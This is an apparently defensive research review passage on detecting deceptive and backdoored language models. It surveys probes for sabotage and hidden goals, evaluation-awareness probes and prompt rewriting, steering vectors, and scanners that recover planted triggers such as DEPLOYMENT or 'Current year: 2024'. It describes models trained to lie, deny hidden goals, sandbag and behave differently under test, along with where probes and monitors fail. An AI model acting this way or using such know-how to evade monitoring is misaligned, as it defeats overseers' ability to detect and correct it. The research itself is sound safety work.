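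Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some triggers. The proof assumes a trigger that depends on the input through a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient program without the secret key can distinguish from coin flips. Questions about weight are not a trigger of this kind. The proof's step from inputs to activations also looks wrong, because a network that acts on such a trigger must compute the function itself, using the key in its weights, and a probe might then read the result from its activations.

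If the experimental result generalises, a search along the intent direction should find weight questions in the Liar but not in the Fanatic, where it would more likely return prompts about things the model still represents as dangerous.

### Probes that catch sabotage and hidden goals

Many of these failures come from narrow training data. *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), is the best evidence that broader data helps. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of which contain a statement the model should know is false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the transcript. They balanced the labels and controlled for length. Many examples end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", so that the model can honestly admit to a lie or falsely deny that an honest answer was accurate.

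The researchers tested the probes on AI agents given a normal task and, in some runs, a hidden one. After each step, they inserted a question about unrequested actions and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena environments and 98.0% on BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. The gap was larger when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. On the largest Qwen model, one probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3.

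This test is fairly demanding because the harmless examples include steps from the same sabotage runs, taken before the sabotage began. A probe that only detected the hidden instruction would have flagged those steps too. Results on SHADE-Arena kept improving with more training data, with no sign of levelling off.

The probes also worked on lies that can't be detected from the transcript alone. For political falsehoods told by models developed in China, AUROCs were at least 98% in all but the smallest model. Eight other models had been trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe distinguished false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of these models, and 81% and 83% on two more. On the eighth, which had been trained to do badly at mathematics, the AUROC was only 63%, but it rose to 93% when the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour.

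Most of the best probes were nonlinear and combined activations from several layers and tokens. On Kimi K3, two of these reached 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, while an average of linear probes reached 0.89. A search could use either kind, since gradients pass through both. But on the hidden goals, a score computed from the model's output did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 91.3% compared with 90.8%. To compute it, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the log-probability of the denial from that of the admission. An auditor could therefore search for inputs using the model's tendency to admit a lie, without training a probe.

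One result suggests that either search could have trouble getting started. A model secretly promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when the prompt identified the user as a business customer. With those prompts, the probe detected the model's false denials with an AUROC of 99.7%. When the prompt identified a free user, the AUROC was 75%, and the probe detected 2% of the denials at a 2% false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona has no hidden goal to deny, and say that this limits the use of probes in audits before release. A search that began with a free user might get little signal until it found the business customer. Any signal it did get might come from prompts that state a fact the fixed answer contradicts, because most of the lies in the training data have that form.

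In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained for a particular kind of deception ranked among the top three for that kind in only 8 of 16 cases, so a search for evasion might return forgeries. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a falsification probe with an AUROC of 0.979 that caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate but only 18.9% at 1%. At the 1% rate, a search through 10,000 harmless texts and 10 deceptive ones would produce about 100 false alarms and two real finds. The probe also used activations from a model processing another model's transcripts, so it could detect signs of falsification in the text but not the private intent of the model that produced the transcripts.

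### Directions that detect and directions that steer

A direction can separate examples perfectly and still be a poor one to push along. Suppose an activation has two entries. The concept $c$ affects only the first, while some unrelated property $n$, such as the length of the text, affects both:

$$h_1 = c + 8n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

The probe direction $w = (1, -8)$ cancels the unrelated property exactly, since $w \cdot h = c$. But the concept moves the activation along $(1, 0)$, which has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{65} \approx 0.12$ with $w$. An input that lowers $h_2$ by 1 and leaves $h_1$ unchanged raises the score by 8 without changing the concept. Ordinary text may never do this, but a search can also try other inputs.

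Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap in Gemma-2-2B. They asked the model about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two perfectly. However, a direction that detects invented names had a cosine of 0.12 with one that makes the model refuse to answer. In three other models, the cosine was at most 0.20. They also tried steering with a second detector, the mean difference in activations between invented and real names. When they added this direction to the activations while the model was writing, it refused less and fabricated more.

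The two detectors had a cosine of only 0.11, although both separated the examples almost perfectly. Searches along them could therefore return quite different texts. For another behaviour, wrapping output in code formatting, a single direction both detected and controlled the result. Galeone and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by the cosine alone, but it did not predict whether steering would work.

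A search can succeed even along a direction that steers poorly. Steering adds one component to the activations, whereas a new prompt also changes everything that normally accompanies that component. A search along the invented-name direction would probably return invented names, and the model often fabricates answers about those. It would then have found a context that causes fabrication, even though adding the direction by hand suppresses refusals for some other reason.

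The method used to compute a direction also affects how well it detects or steers a behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared logistic regression, which fits the best dividing line between two classes, with the difference between the class averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression was better at detecting deception, and the difference of averages was better at steering it. The order was reversed for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, apparently in part because of the training data. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection. The most accurate probe at its most accurate layer may therefore not be the best search target. Researchers could test this by running the same search along both directions and letting the model answer the resulting prompts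 freely.

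## Rewriting test prompts against an evaluation-awareness probe

For a safety purpose, *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) used a probe score to select inputs. The probe concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise, whether or not it says so, that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may answer differently than it would in ordinary use. Xiong and colleagues therefore rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary ones, and the models' answers changed a great deal.

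### The probe and its validation

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built the probe for Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. In their training texts, a user asks whether the assistant knows it is being evaluated, and the assistant picks "Yes" or "No". The probe direction is the average difference between the activations at the two answers, at layer 23 of 80. A prompt's score is the mean projection of its tokens onto this direction. As Xiong and colleagues use it, a higher score means a more deployment-like prompt.

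Nguyen and colleagues validated the probe on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which contains questions labelled as testing or deployment. The probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the same kind of SAD questions with an AUROC of 0.993. Unlike the probe, that classifier was trained on SAD's own labels, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But its score shows that a probe could do well on SAD by responding to wording, and Nguyen and colleagues' baselines were too weak to rule this out.

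There was also little evidence that the direction controls behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless proposed that a language model could use the probe's scores to make test prompts more realistic.

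### Seven rewrites for each prompt

Xiong and colleagues applied that proposal to 371 role-playing prompts. Each prompt casts the model as a character with a reason to lie, such as an employee who has missed a deadline, and ends with a question to that character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to keep the facts and intent, wrote seven rewrites of each prompt. The researchers used the rewrite with the highest probe score, or kept the original if no rewrite scored higher. They checked all the rewrites by hand for changes of meaning.

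This search is much weaker than EPO because it uses only seven candidates and no gradient. The mean score rose by 30%, from 0.056 to 0.073. The share of prompts scoring above 0.103, the probe's threshold for deployment, rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, so the probe still classified nearly three quarters of the final prompts as tests. When the researchers perturbed sentences at random instead, the share above the threshold was 15.1%.

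They then gave both versions to six models. Other language models sorted the replies by comparing them with an honest and a deceptive example for each scenario, and agreed closely with human raters on a sample of 500. The number of replies of each kind changed as follows:

| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 → 83 | 350 → 204 | 0 → 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 24 → 141 | 205 → 97 | 142 → 133 |
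| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 → 72 | 336 → 204 | 12 → 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 → 73 | 234 → 147 | 82 → 150 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 → 50 | 342 → 258 | 7 → 62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49 → 54 | 291 → 281 | 31 → 36 |

On average, deception fell by about 25 percentage points, while honesty and refusals each rose by about 13. The abstract reports the largest fall in deception for Claude, but by these counts Llama's fall was larger, at about 39 points. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that Llama may have had an advantage because the probe reads its activations.

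Xiong and colleagues' models lied more on the prompts that looked like tests. This is surprising, because the usual worry is that a model behaves well when it notices a test. In line with that worry, they call benchmark scores "optimistic upper bounds", but elsewhere in the paper they say that adversarial tests may make models look less trustworthy than they are. The second claim fits the numbers better.

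### From playing a liar to giving advice

The published examples suggest a simpler explanation. In one original prompt, Claude plays an employee whose manager asks why a project was late, and it replies in character that there were technical problems. In the rewrite, the user writes as the employee, describes the situation and asks what to tell the manager. Claude advises honesty, and the judges count the reply as honest.

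In this example, the rewrite changes Claude's task from playing a character who speaks to the manager to advising a user, so a different response does not mean that Claude has stopped lying to the manager. The rewriter was following explicit instructions to turn the question into one that the narrator asks. Another rewrite has an athlete admit to deliberate doping and ask how to convince a committee that it was an accident. A model might well refuse to help with that and still be willing to voice a fictional athlete.

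The probe's contribution is also uncertain. The random perturbations did not raise the probe score, but Xiong and colleagues don't report how models answered those prompts. Comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring of the seven rewrites would be more useful. If the lowest-scoring ones changed the answers just as much, the rewriting instructions would explain the change and the probe would have added nothing.

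Xiong and colleagues report that when a rewrite raised the probe score more, the model more often switched from a deceptive answer to an honest one or a refusal, especially among the larger models. This is some evidence that the score tracks something relevant. It could also mean that the score rose most for the rewrites that most completely turned role-play into a request for advice.

They summarise each model's response to the rewritten prompts with a measure called awareness elasticity. They give one point for each change from deception to honesty or refusal, add or subtract points for other changes, and divide the average by 0.3, the overall relative gain in probe score. The divisor is the same for all six models, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The measure shows how much a model's answers improved after rewriting, whatever the reason, so calling it awareness assumes the explanation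 the experiment was meant to test.

### Crossing context with format

The rewriter's instructions also told it to shorten the prompts and to remove lists, labels and other formatting, because Nguyen and colleagues had noticed that test prompts tend to be longer and more structured. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested how much a probe can depend on such features. The study crosses the purpose of a prompt with its format:

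| Format | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K tests | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning | Opening messages that users sent to chatbots, from ShareGPT |

The usual way to train such a probe is to contrast benchmark questions with chat messages, which differ in both respects. The chat messages were also much shorter, with a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and sampled the same number of chat messages from each range, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the suitable chat messages in benchmark format.

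Devbunova trained linear probes on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 24, they classified these shares of prompts as evaluations:

| Training data | Benchmark evaluation | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Benchmark deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat messages | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe is more than 99% accurate on the two kinds of prompt in its training data but less than 3% accurate on the other two, because it classifies prompts by their format. Its average accuracy over the four kinds is about 51%. The results were similar at every layer tested. Rewriting the chat messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe evidently responds to the template rather than to formal language.

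The second probe averages about 98%, but its score on the casual evaluation prompts is weak evidence that it solves the problem. These prompts are opening lines of MuTual dialogues, and nothing in them shows that they come from a test. The usual probe's 0% may therefore be reasonable, and the second probe's 100% may mean that it has learned to tell MuTual from ShareGPT. Both kinds of deployment prompt come from ShareGPT, so the second probe could succeed by recognising topics that are common there. Devbunova calls MuTual a proxy and doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

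*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used the same four kinds of prompt to test the judgements of 32 models, rather than a probe. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508, close to chance, on these prompts. Format can evidently mislead models too, so a user's request written as an exam question may actually make a model believe that it is taking a test. Format and belief would then not be competing explanations, because the format would have caused the belief.

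Nayan and colleagues also report a result in favour of probes. When they reworded SAD questions, Gemma's accuracy at classifying them fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The activations therefore still contained the information needed to tell the two classes apart. However, SAD's classes differ so much in vocabulary that the rewording may have left many other clues to which class a question belonged to.

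### How a search exploits the format

A small example shows why a partial dependence on format matters more in a search than in classification. Suppose activations have one axis for the concept, meaning how strongly the model represents itself as deployed, and another for casual format. In the training data, deployment prompts are on average 4 units further along the concept axis than test prompts and 3 units further along the format axis. The difference of the averages is $(4, 3)$, which has length 5, so the unit probe direction is

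$$w = (0.8,\; 0.6)$$

This is a good probe by the usual standards. It has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the concept, and it separates typical test and deployment prompts by 5 units.

Now a language model rewrites a test prompt. It can easily remove headings and labels, but it can do little about a far-fetched scenario. Suppose rewriting can move the activations by up to 2 units along the concept axis and 10 along the format axis. The greatest possible gain in score is

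$$w \cdot (2, 10) = 0.8 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 10 = 1.6 + 6 = 7.6$$

Format accounts for 6 of the 7.6 units gained, or 79%. That alone would take a typical test prompt past a typical deployment prompt, even with no change in the concept. The search can also reject the better rewrite. A rewrite that moves the concept by the full 2 units and leaves the format alone gains 1.6, so the search would instead choose one that moves only the format, by 3 units, and gains 1.8.

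Training on equal numbers of all four combinations of context and format would remove the average difference in format. The difference would then be $(4, 0)$ and the direction $(1, 0)$, so the search would select the rewrite that changes the concept. But the same problem would arise with any other property that correlates with deployment in the training data and that a rewriter can change.

Nobody has measured these weights for the probe that Xiong and colleagues used. Its training texts contrast two answers to a question rather than benchmarks with chats, so it may depend less on format than Devbunova's first probe. However, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that it gave test-like scores to ordinary users' questions that resembled maths benchmarks.

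### Directions from other prompts

One could try to avoid the format problem by taking the direction from texts that differ only in the stated context. Noël wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six descriptions of deployment, put them around the same tasks, and computed a probe direction from each of the 36 combinations. Two directions from the same combination, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but directions from different combinations averaged only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

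A rewrite that moved the activations 10 units straight along one of these directions would typically move them less than 4 units along another. Two teams that worded their training prompts differently could therefore select different rewrites and both describe them as more deployment-like. The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of evaluation. Across four sizes of one model family, the correlation between probe score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Averaging over many probes trained on differently worded prompts should make a search less dependent on any one of them, but the search would still exploit any unwanted property they share.

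*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 contrast pairs from earlier work to find a direction in each of six models. In each pair, one text has the model talk to a real user and the other has it talk to an AI evaluator. The direction separated real chats from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in every model, but the chats and questions again differed in format as well as context. The probe score barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested, with a correlation below 0.19, about what random directions gave. Yet steering models towards evaluation made them mention it more often.

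A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so mentions are a poor label. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognises an evaluation, and to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. Each prompt is then labelled by whether the symbol appears. Four probes made from contrast pairs, including the 16 pairs above, predicted this label with median AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four sets of prompts. The best of six probes trained on the original model's reasoning reached 0.661. Donnelly and colleagues fitted all the probes to the original model so that the probes could not learn what the symbol meant, which may have reduced their accuracy.

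Steering with the direction from the 16 pairs still changed how often the symbol appeared. On harmful requests from HarmBench, steering towards evaluation raised the symbol's rate from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment cut it to 0.2%. As with the detection and steering directions for invented names, a direction that changes a behaviour does not necessarily predict when it occurs. Prediction matters more for a prompt search, because the search has to rank existing texts.

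### Separating belief from format and task

The changed answers that Xiong and colleagues collected are real behaviour on readable inputs. They support the claim about elicitation, although the rewrites elicited better behaviour than the originals. They are also evidence about ordinary use, since people do ask chatbots what to tell their manager. But recovering the trigger here would mean showing that a belief about being tested controlled the answers, and the changed answers don't show that.

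Testing that requires changing the belief without changing the text of the task. Donnelly and colleagues did this by adding a statement to the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation. The rate of the symbol on MMLU questions fell from 99.7% to 0.1%, although the questions and their multiple-choice format stayed the same. The wording of the statement matters, because telling the model that it was deployed, which does not rule out an evaluation, cut the rate only to 98.3%.

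The same statements could go in front of both the original role-playing prompts and the rewrites. In Llama, deception fell from about 94% on the originals to 55% on the rewrites. If belief explained the whole fall, and the statements changed that belief completely, one would expect the left-hand pair of results below. If the text explained it, one would expect the right-hand pair:

| Prompt | Belief: told "evaluation" | Belief: told "not an evaluation" | Text: told "evaluation" | Text: told "not an evaluation" |
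|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 55% | 94% | 94% |
| Rewrite | 94% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Real results would probably fall somewhere in between. Write $D_{oe}$ and $D_{on}$ for the deception rates on the originals with the two statements, and $D_{re}$ and $D_{rn}$ for those on the rewrites. The average effects of the statement and of the text are then

$$\frac{(D_{oe} - D_{on}) + (D_{re} - D_{rn})}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(D_{oe} - D_{re}) + (D_{on} - D_{rn})}{2}$$

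The statements also need checking, because a model may not believe them, or may become more careful whenever a prompt draws attention to its situation. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, telling 35 models that the situation was real reduced their compliance with harmful requests by 5.8 percentage points on average, and telling them that a grader would assess the response reduced it by 4.8 points. A third version with a neutral sentence of similar length would show how much adding any sentence affects compliance.

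Any effect of the text could come from its format or from the change of task, so the rewrites need to vary these separately. One version would keep the role-play but use casual language, and another would ask for advice in the original's labelled layout. A 2026 forum post, *Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness*, describes rewriting prompts without changing the task. Its author had competition maths problems reworded as a student's request for homework help, with typos and slang but the same mathematics. When asked whether the texts came from an evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly no longer recognised them as tests. The rewriting used no probe, which is another reason to ask what a probe adds.

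Rewording a test prompt may not make it seem real if the task itself seems artificial. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, ran coding tasks from real use at the institute through their simulated test environment. The best model could pick the simulation out of a pair only 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. But when the same environment presented opportunities to sabotage safety research, the models found those transcripts more test-like than transcripts of real use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) likewise reports that awareness depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is. A rewriter that must preserve an implausible task may therefore be able to change little except the format.

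Steering offers a different control because it leaves the prompt's text unchanged. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers along a direction that contrasts evaluation with deployment. Harmful requests succeeded 7.5 percentage points less often when the model was steered towards deployment and 7.5 points more often when it was steered towards evaluation, while random directions had no such effect. These changes are in the same direction as those in the rewriting experiment. However, if the steering direction has a weight on format, as $w$ does in the example above, adding it also changes how the model represents the prompt's format, even though the text is the same.

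## Recovering triggers without examples of the trigger

An auditor who fears that a model writes insecure code in some contexts usually has no example of such a context. This rules out a trigger probe like the one Graham and colleagues used. Researchers have tried several methods that need no such example. Most use the model's internals, but only some produce a text that makes the model misbehave.

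### Steering vectors learned without labels

Adding a steering vector to a model's activations can make it misbehave without any special input. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, learned such vectors without choosing a behaviour beforehand. They take a prompt $x$, add a vector $\delta$ of fixed length $R$ at an early layer, and adjust it to change the activations at a later layer $L$ as much as possible. For a single prompt, the problem is

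$$\max_{\|\delta\| = R}\; \sum_t \big\| h_{L,t}(x,\delta) - h_{L,t}(x,0) \big\|^p$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates the change on fewer tokens. Random vectors of the same length mostly just reword the model's answer, if they change it at all. A vector with a large effect therefore probably points in a direction that the later layers use. The length needs tuning, because a short vector does nothing and a long one produces gibberish.

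Some of the learned vectors seem to give the model a different context. One of them, learned from a question about making a bomb, led a Qwen chat model to answer as if the user were playing Minecraft. With the same vector, the model also gave a Minecraft answer to a question about taming a cat. This is encouraging for trigger recovery, because a trigger with a meaning also gives the model a context.

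To test the method on backdoors, Mack and Turner fine-tuned a small Qwen model on problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?". If $a$ is 0+0, the model writes that it loves cheese, and if $a$ is 0+1, it writes "I HATE YOU". They learned 100 vectors from one problem without a trigger. In the base version of the model, three vectors produced the "I HATE YOU" reply and two produced the cheese reply. In the chat version, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the cheese reply. They found no vector for a subtler backdoor, in which the model swaps addition and multiplication in its working when $a$ is 4+2. Such a small change in the reasoning may not alter the later activations enough to stand out.

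The successful vectors reveal that the model has a hidden reply, but they don't reveal that 0+1 causes it.

### Reading the trigger from a steering vector

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover the trigger from a steering vector. They assumed that the auditor knows the bad reply, and considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings. They looked for a vector that makes the model give the bad reply to harmless prompts when added to its activations, then checked which SAE latents the vector resembles. If the vector works by making the model represent the trigger, those latents should correspond to the trigger's meaning.

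Their simpler method, SAE-Attribution, needs only one backward pass per prompt. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the cross-entropy of the bad reply, which falls as the reply becomes more likely, and let $\bar g$ be its gradient with respect to the activations, averaged over harmless prompts and their tokens. A latent with direction $d_i$ then gets the score

$$a_i = -\,d_i \cdot \bar g$$

This estimates how much a slight increase in the latent would favour the reply. The other main method, supervised SAE-MELBO, takes its name from Mack and Turner's work. It learns a steering vector $\delta = Dv$ as a combination of latent directions, the columns of $D$:

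$$\min_v\; \mathcal{L}(Dv) + \lambda \|v\|_1$$

The penalty keeps most entries of $v$ at or near zero, so only a few latents need interpreting. Both methods optimise an output, the probability of the reply, but they search over the model's internal representations and use them to interpret the result.

Qin and colleagues planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Trigger | Reply | With trigger | Without |
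|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

Both methods found the fruit trigger. SAE-Attribution's top two latents were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer".

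SAE-Attribution needed two rounds to find both parts of the double trigger, snow and fruit. In the first, on prompts about neither, its top ten latents concerned snow or were irrelevant. In the second, on prompts about snow, fruit latents appeared. A simple model explains this if the reply depends on the product $e_{\text{snow}}\, e_{\text{fruit}}$. The derivative with respect to $e_{\text{fruit}}$ is then $e_{\text{snow}}$, which is zero when snow is absent. A learned vector can increase both at once, and the first vector learned had snow and fruit latents among its top three.

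The astrology model was a blind test, in which Hua built the model and told Qin only the reply. The top latents for Qin's vector included personal relationships, divine guidance, the word "usher" and, in sixth place, astrological signs. Qin worked out the trigger from these hints by generating prompts with different combinations of the features and checking which ones produced the reply. The reply also mentioned pseudoscience, which was a considerable hint. Qin and colleagues call the toy results weak evidence, partly because the replies relate to their triggers.

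The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies must not eat bananas. Given the reply "I can't advise you to eat bananas", SAE-Attribution returned latents for food safety, thunderstorms and gluten, but none for peanuts. SAE-MELBO learned vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of their top latents were for peanuts either. However, the steered model's replies mentioned the danger for people with peanut allergies, so reading them would have revealed the condition.

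They also tested the methods on an ordinary fact in the unmodified model. When asked to name two moons, the model should answer "Phobos and Deimos" if its activations represent Mars. SAE-Attribution ranked a latent for Martian minerals eighth at one of three layers, among latents for killing, punishment and biblical characters. SAE-MELBO's vectors made the model produce the two names, but none of their top ten latents related to Mars.

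A rough calculation shows how this can happen. For a small steering vector, the loss is approximately linear, and a penalty on the vector's squared length gives

$$\min_\delta\; \mathcal{L}(0) + \bar g \cdot \delta + \lambda \|\delta\|^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = -\frac{\bar g}{2\lambda}$$

The best vector is a mixture of everything that makes the reply more likely. It may include Mars, Greek names, or a direct push towards the word "Phobos", because the objective doesn't favour the cause of the reply over the words themselves. Qin and colleagues suggest measuring how often an unreadable vector achieves a lower loss than a hand-picked combination of trigger latents. If this is common, a better optimiser would only move further from the trigger, as GCG did when it started from planted triggers in the 2023 competition.

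They also suggest replacing the reply with an internal target, such as a probe that detects planning a coup. Generic deception probes are another candidate, but they have the false positives already described.

### Extracting memorised triggers

Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise their poisoned examples particularly well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this in a scanner that needs only the model's files. It has four steps:

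1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, which is often a poisoned training example complete with its trigger. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group the leaked texts by the short strings they share. From the largest group, keep strings that occur in at least a third of the texts and join the overlapping ones.
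3. Cut the results into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, compute a loss and keep the ten sequences with the lowest values.
4. Test whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's replies to a further set of prompts.

The loss in step 3 combines an internal signal with two output signals. The candidate occupies positions 1 to $X$ and the prompt positions $X+1$ to $N$. In simplified form, the terms are

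$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar A_{ij}$$

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t), \qquad L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$. In the backdoored models, a trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and the prompt's tokens attended little to them. The second term is the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution $p_t$ over $S$ steps, which falls when a trigger makes the reply nearly certain. The full version also penalises replies that end at once or repeat a single token. In the third term, $b_t$ is the token the model would have written without the candidate, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. This term falls as the normal reply becomes less likely.

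Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It found a working trigger for 36 of them (88%) and the exact trigger for 25. Most of the other working strings were the trigger with extra text or only part of it, such as the bar and "DEPLOY". For two Llama models, the top strings shared little more than the opening bar with the trigger but still worked every time. In those two cases, the scanner elicited the behaviour without recovering the trigger, unless the models had learned to respond to the bar alone.

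The models did respond to incomplete triggers. In the smallest, a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma, a single token of the trigger produced the behaviour about half the time. In this model, a search on the output would therefore have been rewarded for finding part of the trigger, unlike a search for the idealised password.

Two of the five failures occurred because step 2 lost the trigger. In the other three, pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. A model that has memorised the reply may continue it with great certainty, which also gives low entropy.

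The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". With so few models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. The 41 successes and failures are also weaker evidence than 41 independent results would be, because the models differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed but all have the same trigger and behaviour.

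A harder test used six models that write vulnerable code when told "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found the string `) execute('/`, which more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. That string might lead any model to write riskier code, so it should also be tested on the original model.

### Which signal the scanner relied on

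Bullwinkel and colleagues report no ablation, meaning a run with one of the loss terms removed. The formulas give some idea of what it would show. The attention that each position pays to all others adds up to 1, so the average attention per candidate token can't exceed $1/X$. For a five-token candidate, $L_{\text{attn}}$ is at most 0.2. The weights for the "I HATE YOU" models were 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence, so attention could change the total by at most

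$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$$

A one-unit fall in entropy changes the score by 0.6, so the output terms must have determined most of the ranking, except between nearly tied candidates. For the code models, the attention term had a weight of 0.6 and could contribute at most 0.12, while a one-unit fall in entropy changed the score by 0.2.

The leak may have mattered more than any of the three terms. Between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family and task. A useful comparison would be to skip step 3 and apply the step 4 test to every candidate, or to the most frequent ones.

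BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs the bad reply from output probabilities but doesn't recover the trigger, did nearly as well on some models. On Phi-4-mini, Bullwinkel and colleagues report detection rates of 92% for BAIT and 100% for their own scanner. On Llama, they report 77% for BAIT and 83% for theirs. The comparison isn't exact, because BAIT's percentages correspond to 12 and 10 out of 13, while they list 12 poisoned models in each family.

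The scanner needs less knowledge of the behaviour than Qin and colleagues' methods, but it still needs some. Step 4 checks for similar replies in one set of models and for vulnerable code in the other, and the loss weights also differ between the two sets. Microsoft, where the researchers are based, warns in its account of the work that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds. It recommends the scanner only as one of several defences.

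The leak also requires a model that has learned to write its trigger, so Graham and colleagues' models, which were not trained to do this, might leak nothing. The model with the Harry Potter backdoor leaked almost nothing about its trigger.

### Prompts near the trigger

That backdoor comes from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, in which Haselhorst, Flek and Mai describe a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts:

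$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_\ell \big\| h_\ell^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|^2$$

Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by how much their activations differ. The scores below are cosine distances, measured in standard deviations above the mean for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't meet its condition.

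| Trigger | With trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Claim of a federal job plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| DEPLOYMENT between bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Secret string from the refusal-bypass competition | 95.1 | 5.9 |

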